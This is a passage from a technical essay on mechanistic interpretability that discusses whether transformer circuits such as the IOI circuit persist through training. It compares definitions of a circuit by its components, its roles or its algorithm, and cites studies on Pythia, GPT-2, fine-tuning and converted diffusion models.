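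Many of the added heads could probably already help before fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues kept only Goat's larger circuit in Llama-7B, accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. They suspect this removed heads that worked against the right answer.

Connections can change more than heads during fine-tuning. In mathematical tasks, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes, and that both changed less often over time. This doesn't establish that the model learned a new algorithm, especially since the edges found depend heavily on the search. Of the 464 edges that Méloux and colleagues found at least once in GPT-2 small, only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

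### Circuits for new facts

Continued training can also build new circuits. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on biographies of invented people. They used EAP-IG to find the circuits that recalled each person's city, field of study and employer, keeping a fixed number of edges for each model (for example, 8,000 in GPT-2 small, about a quarter of the total).

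They measured how concentrated the circuit was by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$$

Here $P(e)$ is an edge's share of the total importance. Four equally important edges have an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has 85% of the importance and the others have 5% each, the entropy is 0.59.

Entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The turning point came at epoch 7 of 25 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 of 15 in GPT-2 medium, and epoch 1 in the other two models. The circuit's similarity to its final form also rose more slowly after the turning point. Ou and colleagues call the period before this point "formation" and the period after it "optimisation".

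The roles of the heads changed mainly during formation. In a prompt that ends with "lives in the city of", a relation head responds to "city" and supports many city names, while a mover head responds to the person's name and extracts information about that person. In the two GPT-2 models, mover heads rose from almost none and relation heads became less common. Both proportions then levelled off while recall kept improving, but stable proportions don't show that the same heads kept each role.

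Ou and colleagues also tested the connections separately from the weights by applying the list of edges from one checkpoint of GPT-2 small to the model at other checkpoints. None of the lists performed better as training continued through formation, but all of them improved during optimisation. Lists from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better on average than lists from before it. The later connections were therefore more useful, but they needed further changes in the weights to work well.

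This is good evidence of new roles and connections, but the models were learning facts they had not known, so it doesn't show one working algorithm replacing another. Ou and colleagues did not test whether the steps of recall stayed the same after the turning point. When they trained GPT-2 small on a further set of invented facts, more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed. The model also forgot some of what it had learned, though mixing in some of the earlier data reduced this, so in this case performance changed along with the circuit.

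### From left-to-right prediction to diffusion

A larger change in training might be more likely to produce a new algorithm. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied autoregressive models that developers had converted into masked diffusion models. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens over one or more steps and can use the text on both sides of them.

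The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. The IOI and greater-than tasks depend mainly on earlier text. In Countdown, the model must write an expression that reaches a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) for 24, and in infilling, it must supply a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence. For each task, the researchers used 500 examples that both models in a pair got right and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores. They also calculated the average layer of the components involved, weighted by importance.

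| Task | Model pair | Jaccard similarity of edges | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen / Dream | 0.193 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen / Dream | 0.290 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen / Dream | 0.008 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
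| Infilling | Qwen / Dream | 0.225 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| | LLaMA / DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On Countdown, Qwen and Dream shared about 16 of their 1,000 edges, compared with about 324 on IOI. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves much of the old computation when that computation suits the task, and reorganises it when the task requires information from the whole sequence.

The shift to earlier layers is better evidence for this than the edge overlap. Qwen and Dream overlapped slightly more on infilling, which the study classes as reorganised, than on IOI, which it classes as largely preserved. The average layer moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier on Countdown and infilling in both pairs, but not on IOI. This pattern held when Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts and when they kept as few as 50 edges.

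Ablations showed that performance depended on the selected parts. On IOI, removing the shared edges lowered accuracy to 28.1%, while removing as many random edges from outside the shared set left it at 92.4%. This isn't an equal comparison, though, because the shared edges may simply be the strongest ones in both models. On Countdown, ablating selected components in layers 2 to 8 lowered the converted model's accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while the control ablations left it at 89.4%. The starting accuracy of 91.2% is far above the 47.7% for Dream and 32.2% for DiffuLLaMA on the full Countdown set, and the study does not explain the difference.

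Kong and colleagues caution that their 1,000-edge subgraphs are not complete circuits. They did not identify the steps that either model uses to solve Countdown, so a new algorithm is plausible but unproven. Their examples cover only the 20% of Countdown problems that both models in a pair solved. Conversion changed the training data, the objective and the way of generating text, so the comparison can't establish which of these caused the shift.

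### Four combinations of heads and algorithms

Of these cases, Countdown comes closest to a change in both heads and algorithm, but it can't go in that cell of the table because there is no test of the steps. The Clock and Pizza networks can't go there either, because they come from separate training runs. In the table, "kept" means mostly kept, since Goat-7B's circuit gained many heads and the first-layer heads in the in-context learning model changed roles.

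| | Algorithm kept | Algorithm changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads kept** | Entity tracking after fine-tuning (Prakash and colleagues) | In-context learning giving way to stored labels (Singh and colleagues) |
| **Heads changed** | IOI during the pretraining of Pythia (Tigges and colleagues) | |

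## Whether a circuit is its components, their roles or its algorithm

When a model's heads change but its algorithm does not, whether the circuit has persisted depends on what "circuit" means. Tigges and colleagues define a circuit by its components, as a minimal faithful subgraph, but they report that the algorithm and the types of head involved persist.

Other definitions also identify a circuit by its components. Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance, and they accept that the circuit therefore depends on the search method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that a circuit be minimal because finding the smallest one is computationally intractable. Under their definition, adding a component that contributes nothing produces a different circuit.

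The search method can affect which components a circuit includes more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits found by EAP-IG with those found by another attribution method, RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. A model can also contain several faithful subgraphs for one task, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found, so "the IOI circuit" may not refer to a single subgraph even at one checkpoint.

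### The same heads and connections

The most concrete criterion requires the circuits at checkpoints $s$ and $t$ to have the same nodes and the same edges:

$$V_s = V_t \quad \text{and} \quad E_s = E_t$$

Both Jaccard similarities are then 1. This comparison makes sense within one training run, where head (4,6) at one checkpoint develops from head (4,6) at the previous checkpoint, but it makes little sense between separately trained models, where a head's number within its layer is arbitrary.

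Requiring two circuits to be identical is very strict when the search that finds them is noisy. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, offers a graded version. Each edge is scored by how much the performance measure changes when researchers ablate that edge. Two circuits are α-equivalent if the rank correlation between their edge scores is at least α.

Sun applied this to Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2b as it added two numbers of one to eight digits each, and computed a set of edge scores for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. With the threshold α at 0.4, all 64 combinations belonged to one group. At 0.6 they split into about five groups, including one for sums in which the first number was longer. The number of addition circuits in the model therefore depends on the threshold.

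This measure could easily miss a replaced head because it ranks every edge in the model, including thousands that do almost nothing. For $n$ edges whose ranks differ by $d_i$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If the most and least important of ten edges swap ranks, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.02. In a model with 32,491 edges, like GPT-2 small, the same swap lowers it only to 0.9996.

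### The same roles, connected in the same way

A more abstract criterion ignores which head performs a role. Let $r_t(u)$ be the role of component $u$ at checkpoint $t$, according to tests such as the copy score. We can then reduce the circuit to a graph of roles:

$$G_t = \{(r_t(u), r_t(v)) : (u,v) \in E_t\}$$

This graph connects the S-inhibition role to the name-mover role if at least one S-inhibition head feeds at least one name-mover head. Two circuits count as the same if their graphs match ($G_s = G_t$), even if the number of heads in each role differs.

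Suppose name-mover B replaces name-mover A. If B now takes input from the S-inhibition heads, as A did, the role graph is unchanged. If B gets information about the repeated name in some other way, the graph may change even though both heads pass the copying test. The graph should also record whether a role helps or hurts, since copy suppression has opposite effects in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m.

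### The same algorithm under causal abstraction

The most abstract of the three criteria compares the steps of the computation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. They liken this level of description to one that cognitive scientists use for the mind, which lies between brain chemistry and outward behaviour.

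The theory treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from other variables. An alignment links the two by assigning each variable of the algorithm a set of network components and a function that converts their activations into the variable's value.

A simple algorithm for the IOI task needs one intermediate variable, $P$, which is the position of the repeated name in the first clause. The answer is the name at the other position. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", $P$ is 1, so the answer is the second name, "Mary". We can align $P$ with the S-inhibition heads and test the alignment with an interchange intervention:

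1. Run the network on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where $P$ is 2, and store the output of the S-inhibition heads.
2. Run the original sentence with that stored output in place of the heads' own.
3. In the algorithm, set $P$ to 2 for the original sentence. The answer becomes the first name, "John".
4. Check whether the network now prefers "John" too.

Wang and colleagues' formula for GPT-2 small predicts a logit difference of −2.31 + 0.99, or −1.32, when only the position signal changes. The network would therefore give "John" the higher logit on average, in agreement with the algorithm.

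*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures an alignment by its interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 0.5 would mean little here, because if the two sentences were chosen at random, $P$ would be the same in both half the time, and the network would agree with the algorithm in those cases even if the chosen heads did nothing. It is better to count only interventions that change the algorithm's answer.

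*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats agreement under these interventions as evidence for the alignment. Agreement isn't proof, because researchers test only a sample of interventions. The output of the S-inhibition heads carries both the repeated name and its position, so an alignment that gives each variable its own heads cannot separate the two signals. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cases like this, where variables share components.

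Two checkpoints implement the same algorithm in this sense if a single high-level model fits both, each through its own alignment. The alignments can use completely different heads. But researchers have to choose the level of detail first. Any two models that give the same outputs share the description "turn the input into the output", and Sun and Toneva prove that if any shared description is enough, equivalence means only giving the same outputs.

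### The name-mover change in Pythia-160m

Head (4,6) of Pythia-160m passed the copying test from about 4 billion to about 30 billion tokens. At the end of training, it was an induction head in the IOI circuit. The three criteria give different answers about whether the circuit persisted:

| Criterion | Did the IOI circuit stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Same heads and connections | No, because other components entered and left, although (4,6) may have stayed in the circuit throughout |
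| Same roles, connected in the same way | Possibly, if the remaining name-movers received the same kind of signal |
| Same algorithm | Probably, but without a direct test |

The first criterion is strict about the circuit as a whole but could miss this change. If (4,6) belonged to the circuit both as a name-mover and as an induction head, this criterion would treat it as the same node in both roles.

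Whether the circuit's roles persisted depends on how head (4,6) was connected when it copied names. In the final circuit, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 6 and 7 and the name-movers are in layers 8 to 10. Head (4,6) is in layer 4, so it could never have received a signal from those S-inhibition heads. Either heads in earlier layers sent it a signal indicating which name to avoid, or it copied names without that information.

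Under the second possibility, the early role of head (4,6) differed slightly from that of name-movers in the final circuit. This is plausible because (4,6) became a name-mover when the model had seen about 4 billion tokens and still gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The copy score can't settle this because it doesn't measure where the head attends.

Tigges and colleagues did not align a high-level model with the network at different checkpoints, so the main evidence that the algorithm persists is that their three ratios stayed steady.

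### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Causal abstraction requires a candidate algorithm, which is hard to write down for most tasks. Sun and Toneva therefore ask whether two models share an algorithm without describing it. They call two descriptions interpretively equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

One measure of how far two descriptions are from equivalence is the largest distance from any implementation in either description's set to its nearest neighbour in the other set. If one set were at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the other at 1, 2 and 5, the measure would be 3, because the implementation at 5 is 3 away from its nearest neighbour, at 2.

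Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called congruity:

1. In each model, find components that can change without affecting performance on the task.
2. Alter those components in different ways to make several versions of each model. These versions should all implement the same algorithm as the original.
3. Draw two versions of model 1 and two of model 2, and record their internal activations on the same inputs.
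4. Measure the distance between two versions by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other.
5. Check whether a version of model 1 is closer to the other version of model 1 than to a version of model 2. Then do the same starting from model 2.
6. Repeat with new draws. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the proportions of draws in which the version of the same model was closer, starting from model 1 and model 2 respectively.

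$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |p_1 + p_2 - 1|$$

If the two sets of versions are indistinguishable, each proportion is about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If versions of the same model are always closer, both proportions are 1 and congruity is 0. Proportions of 0.9 and 0.8 give a congruity of 0.3.

Sun and Toneva tested the procedure on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four first sorted the numbers, and one of these then checked that odd and even numbers alternated. The other two looked for duplicates. One of them replaced each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then checked whether any count repeated.

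They turned each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and two to eight heads per layer, to respond to interventions as the original program would. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. Models with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting programs and the other two. Congruity therefore separated the broad methods and reflected partial similarity between programs that share a step.

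Their theory limits what similar activations can show. The distance $d_{\text{interp}}$ between two descriptions satisfies

$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + \text{error}$$

Here $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the distance between the models' activations, and each $\kappa$ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same description. "Find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other" is a loose description that very different networks could implement, so its $\kappa$ would be large. The bound would then not guarantee that two models with similar activations have similar descriptions.

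### GPT-2 and Pythia on the same task

Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the IOI task. They made ten versions of each model by replacing the outputs of heads outside the IOI circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with the names exchanged. They recorded activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

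The families look much more alike when compared by roles. Without GPT-2's backup heads, the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m have seven distinct roles between them and share five, a Jaccard similarity of 0.71. Both circuits also follow the same three steps. The Jaccard and congruity scores are on different scales, but the role comparison suggests variations on one method, while the congruity score is closer to what Sun and Toneva found for unrelated methods.

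One explanation is that congruity detects the difference in the last step, where Pythia-160m relies more on suppressing "John" and GPT-2 small relies more on copying "Mary". These are different algorithms at a fine level of detail, and Sun and Toneva treat them that way.

The families also differ in training data, tokenisation and the arrangement of their layers, which could affect activations without changing how the models solve the task. The two GPT-2 models trained by a Stanford group could help separate these explanations. They belong to the GPT-2 family, but suppression helps them as it helps Pythia. If congruity tracks the last step of the algorithm, they should be closer to Pythia than OpenAI's models are.

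Two pairs do not fit the division neatly. Congruity was elevated between Pythia-160m and GPT-2 medium, and between Pythia-410m and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-movers might explain this, but they did not test it. They also treat Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8b as equivalent, although only the larger model has duplicate-token heads, so it seems two models can have high congruity even when some roles differ.

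The formula can also give a congruity of 1 when the two sets are easy to tell apart. Suppose the versions of model 1 are tightly clustered and those of model 2 are spread widely around them. A version of model 1 would always be closer to another version of model 1 than to any version of model 2, so $p_1$ would be 1. A version of model 2 might always be closer to model 1 than to another version of model 2, so $p_2$ would be 0, and congruity would be 1. Reporting $p_1$ and $p_2$ separately would reveal the difference.

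Sun and Toneva did not compare checkpoints of one model, and apparently no other published study has used congruity to do so. Congruity would be a natural way to compare checkpoints of Pythia-160m, but the results would need controls. Neighbouring checkpoints might have high congruity simply because their weights are similar, while distant ones might have low congruity because training on other text had changed their activations. The small model in which stored labels replaced in-context learning would be a useful control, since its strategy changed within one run. Congruity should fall more across that change than over an equally long period of training without a change in strategy.

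### Trott's five axes

A single answer to whether two circuits are the same may hide useful information. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, instead proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models can correspond:

| Axis | Question |
|---|---|
| Functional | Do the components perform the same function? |
| Developmental | Do they appear at a similar point in training? |
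| Positional | Are they in the same layer, or at the same relative depth? |
| Relational | Do they interact with other components in the same way? |
| Configurational | Do they occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations? |

Trott considers matching function the minimum requirement for similarity, and matches on the other axes additional evidence. In Pythia-160m, head (4,6) and the final name-movers match in function, at least as measured by the copy score, but they differ in position and probably in their relations to the S-inhibition heads.

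Circuits that match in one respect may differ in another. Trott measured how strongly heads attend to the previous token in nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. Strong previous-token heads consistently appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, but their location varied more. In Pythia-14m, they usually formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

This experiment doesn't show whether one head later took over the role from another. Trott tracked the highest score of any head, which would stay the same if one head replaced another of equal strength. He also tested only a few checkpoints after step 1,000, and the scores measure attention, not how the heads affect predictions.

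The functional axis also needs a definition. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the example of two circuits whose removal changes behaviour in similar ways. By that standard, a Clock circuit and a Pizza circuit for modular addition could count as functionally the same, because removing either would stop the network from adding. To tell whether the algorithm persisted, researchers also need to compare the intermediate steps.

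### What reuse at a later checkpoint requires

Researchers who ablate, edit or monitor a particular head need that head to keep the same role. In Pythia 1B, three of the early induction heads that Xu followed no longer mattered for the task by the end of training, so someone who had ablated them to suppress copying would have had to find other heads to ablate.

A monitor on a head may need recalibrating even if the head keeps its role. Head (8,9) in Pythia-160m attended more strongly to the second "John" at the end of training than at 10 billion tokens, so a monitor with a threshold set for the final model could miss suppression at the earlier checkpoint. An edit to the head's weights is even more fragile, because further training can change those weights directly.

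A circuit's components can sometimes be reused after further training, as when Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-7B's circuit still worked in fine-tuned versions of the model. A fixed list of components may be less useful over a full pretraining run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for different inputs to the same task shared components most consistently within the first 32 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training. They shared components less consistently afterwards, so a single list became a less accurate description of how the model handled the task.

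A monitor for name-movers in general works as long as the role persists. Researchers could recalculate the copy score at each checkpoint and monitor whichever heads pass. This takes much less work than a new circuit analysis, but it would miss a head that did the job in an unfamiliar way. Researchers could choose the head to ablate in the same way at each checkpoint.

The algorithm alone may be enough to explain why the model answers "Mary". Researchers can also test this explanation without finding any heads. A second mention of "Mary" made GPT-2 small less accurate, and they can repeat that test at every checkpoint. If accuracy did not fall, that would count against the old explanation, but a fall would not rule out another algorithm with the same behaviour.

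### The case for each usage

If a circuit is defined as its components, researchers can test its faithfulness directly. They can remove the rest of the network and measure how well the components perform alone, without first deciding what any head does. This definition also suits interventions, which have to act on parts of the network. But a trivial change to the list of components produces a new circuit, even if the change came from the method used to find them.

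Defining the circuit by its roles is closer to how researchers compare models. It explains why they can recognise the IOI circuit in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m although the head labels do not match. But whether two models count as having the same circuit then depends on which roles researchers know how to test for and where they set the thresholds.

People usually study circuits to learn how a model solves a task, which is a reason to identify a circuit with its algorithm. An explanation of the algorithm can still be right after one head replaces another. But whether two circuits run the same algorithm depends on which variables we use to describe it, and more than one algorithm may fit the same network.

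"The IOI circuit persisted" could mean that head (4,6) still matters, that some head still copies names, or that the model still answers by excluding the repeated name. Each claim needs a different experiment. In Pythia-160m, for example, head (4,6) could still matter even if it no longer copies names. Such claims are clearer when "circuit" refers only to the components at a stated checkpoint, and the roles or the algorithm are named when those are what persisted.

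## Whether a network implements one determinate algorithm

The claim that a model kept its algorithm while its heads changed assumes the model had one particular algorithm at each checkpoint. But several algorithms may fit the same network equally well, just as several sets of heads can pass the same faithfulness test. If so, describing the algorithm instead of the heads would not by itself give researchers something stable to track.

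### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched in two directions:

- **Location first.** They listed every possible circuit, ran each one on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that was consistent with the activations.
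- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They kept an alignment only if the network and the algorithm agreed after every interchange intervention.

The search that began by locating circuits found 85 perfect ones with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The search that began with candidate algorithms found 159 perfect alignments with the network, including at least one for each of the two algorithms. Neither search identified a single algorithm or a single location in the network.

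Some of this variety comes from forcing a graded activation into two values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0 when both are 1. The neuron computes "neither input is 1" if we count it as "on" above 0.75, and "not both inputs are 1" if we count it as "on" above 0.25. Both readings fit every activation. The same thing happened in a second network of the same size. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in that network, and one neuron computes "not both" in 12 and "neither" in the other 12.

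The causal test was more selective. In this second network, only 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed it. Two of the four are

$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND NOT } (A \text{ AND } B)$$

$$\text{NOT}\,\big[(A \text{ AND } B) \text{ OR NOT } (A \text{ OR } B)\big]$$

These formulas use the same neurons and differ only in which value of each intermediate step we call 0 and which 1. The other two formulas add a step that never changes the answer. The surviving algorithms are therefore more alike than you would expect from their number. Their location was still not unique, since either of two neurons could represent "A OR B".

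Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the location-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians leave out networks in which a search found nothing. The location-first counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one location-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

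Language models might have fewer competing explanations than these results suggest, because they have to perform many tasks with the same weights. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But larger size did not by itself eliminate competing explanations. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

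### What this means for comparing checkpoints

Suppose algorithms P and Q both fit an early checkpoint, and Q and R both fit a later one. A researcher who finds P at the early checkpoint and R at the later one will report that the algorithm changed, although Q fits both. Another researcher who tests only Q will report that the algorithm persisted, although P no longer fits, so something in the network must have changed. A claim that the algorithm stayed the same is therefore open to the same objection as a claim that the heads stayed the same, because the conclusion can depend on which candidate the researcher tested.

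Allowing more kinds of alignment can greatly increase the number of algorithms that fit a network. In many studies, researchers re-express a layer's activations in new coordinates, exchange some of those coordinates between two inputs, and convert the result back. They usually allow only linear conversions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this limit, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the network's activations differ for every input.

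They also tried this on the IOI task in Pythia models, using a simpler algorithm than the one Wang and colleagues described. Its one intermediate variable records whether the names follow the pattern "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". In Pythia-410m, a highly flexible conversion gave near-perfect agreement at every checkpoint they tested, including the untrained network, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. By this test, the algorithm would have been present since before training began.

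Two restrictions made the test more informative. With linear conversions, agreement was close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. When the test sentences used names that were not used to fit the conversion, even the flexible version did badly, so it had probably memorised facts about particular names. However, Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear conversions. Linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

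### Prompts that repeat both names

An algorithm can fit one prompt format and fail on another, as "discard the repeated name" does when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how GPT-2 small still usually chooses correctly, using two new formats:

- **DoubleIO:** the usual John and Mary prompt, with "Mary was happy." inserted after the first clause, so that both names occur twice
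- **TripleIO:** the same, with "Mary sat on a bench." added after that, so that "Mary" occurs three times

They tested 200 prompts in each format on the whole model and on Wang and colleagues' circuit, with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated.

| Format | Logit difference of model | Logit difference of circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
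| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

On DoubleIO, the model's logit difference means that it assigns "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John". Nainani and colleagues report that the model prefers "Mary" about 89% of the time, but this seems to be the same ratio written as a percentage, not the share of correct answers. The TripleIO result also counts against the modified rule "discard the name that occurs most often", because in TripleIO that name is "Mary".

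Oddly, the circuit outperforms the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the full model, the second "John" and the second "Mary" both activate the heads that detect repetition. The circuit includes only the route from the second "John", because researchers found it using sentences in which no other name was repeated. Ablating everything else therefore removes the signal that "Mary" is also repeated, so the remaining heads receive a signal only about "John" and correctly suppress that name.

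The "S2 Hacking" effect is clearest in the S-inhibition head (8,6). In the full model, this head attends about equally to the second mention of each name, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as strongly to "John" as to "Mary". The circuit's high score therefore doesn't explain how the full model solves these prompts.

Nainani and colleagues repeated the path-patching analysis on the new formats. The model used the same 26 heads, with 10 additional edges for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. Adding the 10 edges for DoubleIO lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, or from 129% to 77% of the model's.

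It is only partly clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Two other S-inhibition heads, (7,3) and (7,9), favour the second "John" even in the full model. The order of the names in the first clause also matters. The logit difference was about 2.8 when "Mary" came first and 1.2 when "John" did. The researchers suggest that previous-token head (2,2) contributes to the choice, since it attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first.

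Here the stated algorithm failed even though the heads stayed the same, whereas in the Pythia models it seemed to hold while the heads changed. A better description might be that every repeated name produces a signal to suppress it, and other cues, such as word order, affect which signal is stronger. On ordinary IOI prompts, this description gives the same answers as "discard the repeated name", so those prompts can't show which one is right.

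An even simpler rule, "never give the name mentioned last", is correct on all three formats. One could distinguish it from the original rule with a prompt such as "John was thirsty. John and Mary went to the store, and a clerk gave a drink to". Discarding the repeated name leaves "Mary", while discarding the last name leaves "John". Tigges and colleagues used only ordinary IOI prompts to study the Pythia models through training, so their results would not reveal a change in how the models handle any of these other formats.

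### Three ways to defend the claim

Restricting the claim to a stated set of inputs makes it more accurate but doesn't make the algorithm unique. If "discard the repeated name" describes only sentences with one repeated name, DoubleIO is not a counterexample. But any rule that works on a wide range of prompts also works on part of that range, so narrowing the range can't eliminate competing rules and may admit more. For example, "discard the name that occurs most often" fails on TripleIO but works on ordinary IOI prompts. Restricting the inputs wouldn't help with XOR either, because the competing explanations already agreed on all four possible inputs.

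Researchers can also add interventions that distinguish between the candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if at least one explanation fits the network exactly, adding interventions can rule out other explanations but cannot bring back any already ruled out. More than one may still remain, since the XOR algorithms had already passed every interchange intervention.

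The same paper recommends running the analysis on networks that should not contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights or partly trained checkpoints. With $B$ such networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 are enough to get below 0.05. In a study of training, checkpoints from before the model learned the task are a convenient control. An alignment that also succeeds on those checkpoints is poor evidence that an algorithm persisted later.

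A third reply treats an algorithm as a class of equivalent implementations. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* does this for computer programs. Under the strictest definition of equivalence, every program is its own algorithm, while the loosest groups together all programs that perform the same operation. An intermediate definition could ignore exchanges of the labels 0 and 1, which would make the two XOR formulas above the same algorithm. This removes some of the apparent disagreement, but researchers must first decide which differences to ignore.

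Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures what people mean by the same algorithm. Training illustrates one difficulty. Suppose a model at first chooses "Mary" entirely by copying her name, and at each checkpoint relies 1% less on copying and 1% more on suppressing "John". We would probably say that neighbouring checkpoints use the same algorithm. If sameness is an equivalence relation, it is transitive, so the first and last checkpoints must also use the same algorithm, even though one only copies and the other only suppresses.

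A graded measure avoids this problem. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, proposes a distance between programs based on the transformations that turn one into another without changing what it computes. In the example, each pair of neighbours would be close and the two ends far apart. For language models, Sun and Toneva's congruity score, which estimates interpretive equivalence, is also graded.

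Researchers may not need to find a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. On this practical view, a description of the IOI algorithm persists if it correctly predicts the effects of a stated set of experiments at both checkpoints. This claim is weaker than saying the model kept its one true algorithm, but researchers can test it directly.

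### How detailed the description is

Whether an algorithm persists also depends on how much detail its description includes. Zhong and colleagues distinguish the Clock and Pizza networks by the operations they use, whereas *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, and both descriptions can be correct. The theorem uses a number's remainders to identify it within a range. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 is 8.

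The first step of the IOI algorithm has the same ambiguity. "Detect the repeated name" fits both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, but "detect it with duplicate-token heads" fits only GPT-2 small, because Pythia-160m has no such heads. If a model lost its duplicate-token heads during training and used induction heads instead, only the broad description would still fit.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether different brain states can realise the same mental state. Many have held that they can. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, challenge this view, partly because neuroscientists themselves use psychological measures to decide where one brain area ends and another begins. According to the blog post *What is “the grain problem”?*, they also suggest that the view is appealing because it describes psychology coarsely and brains finely. The post adds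 that it is hard to say what coarse and fine would mean for brains.

We can describe a transformer by its weights, its heads or its layers. When we say a circuit has "the same algorithm with different heads", we describe the algorithm broadly, as three steps, but identify each head by number. If we described the heads just as broadly, as "later heads that copy names", they would seem to persist too. If we described the algorithm in finer detail, for example by how much it relies on suppression, it might turn out to have changed.

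The claim still has content, because even a broad description can stop being true. In the small model that Singh and colleagues studied, "find the matching image and copy its label" described the early strategy but not the later one. But a description such as "turn the prompt into the right name" is true whenever the model is accurate, whatever happens inside it.

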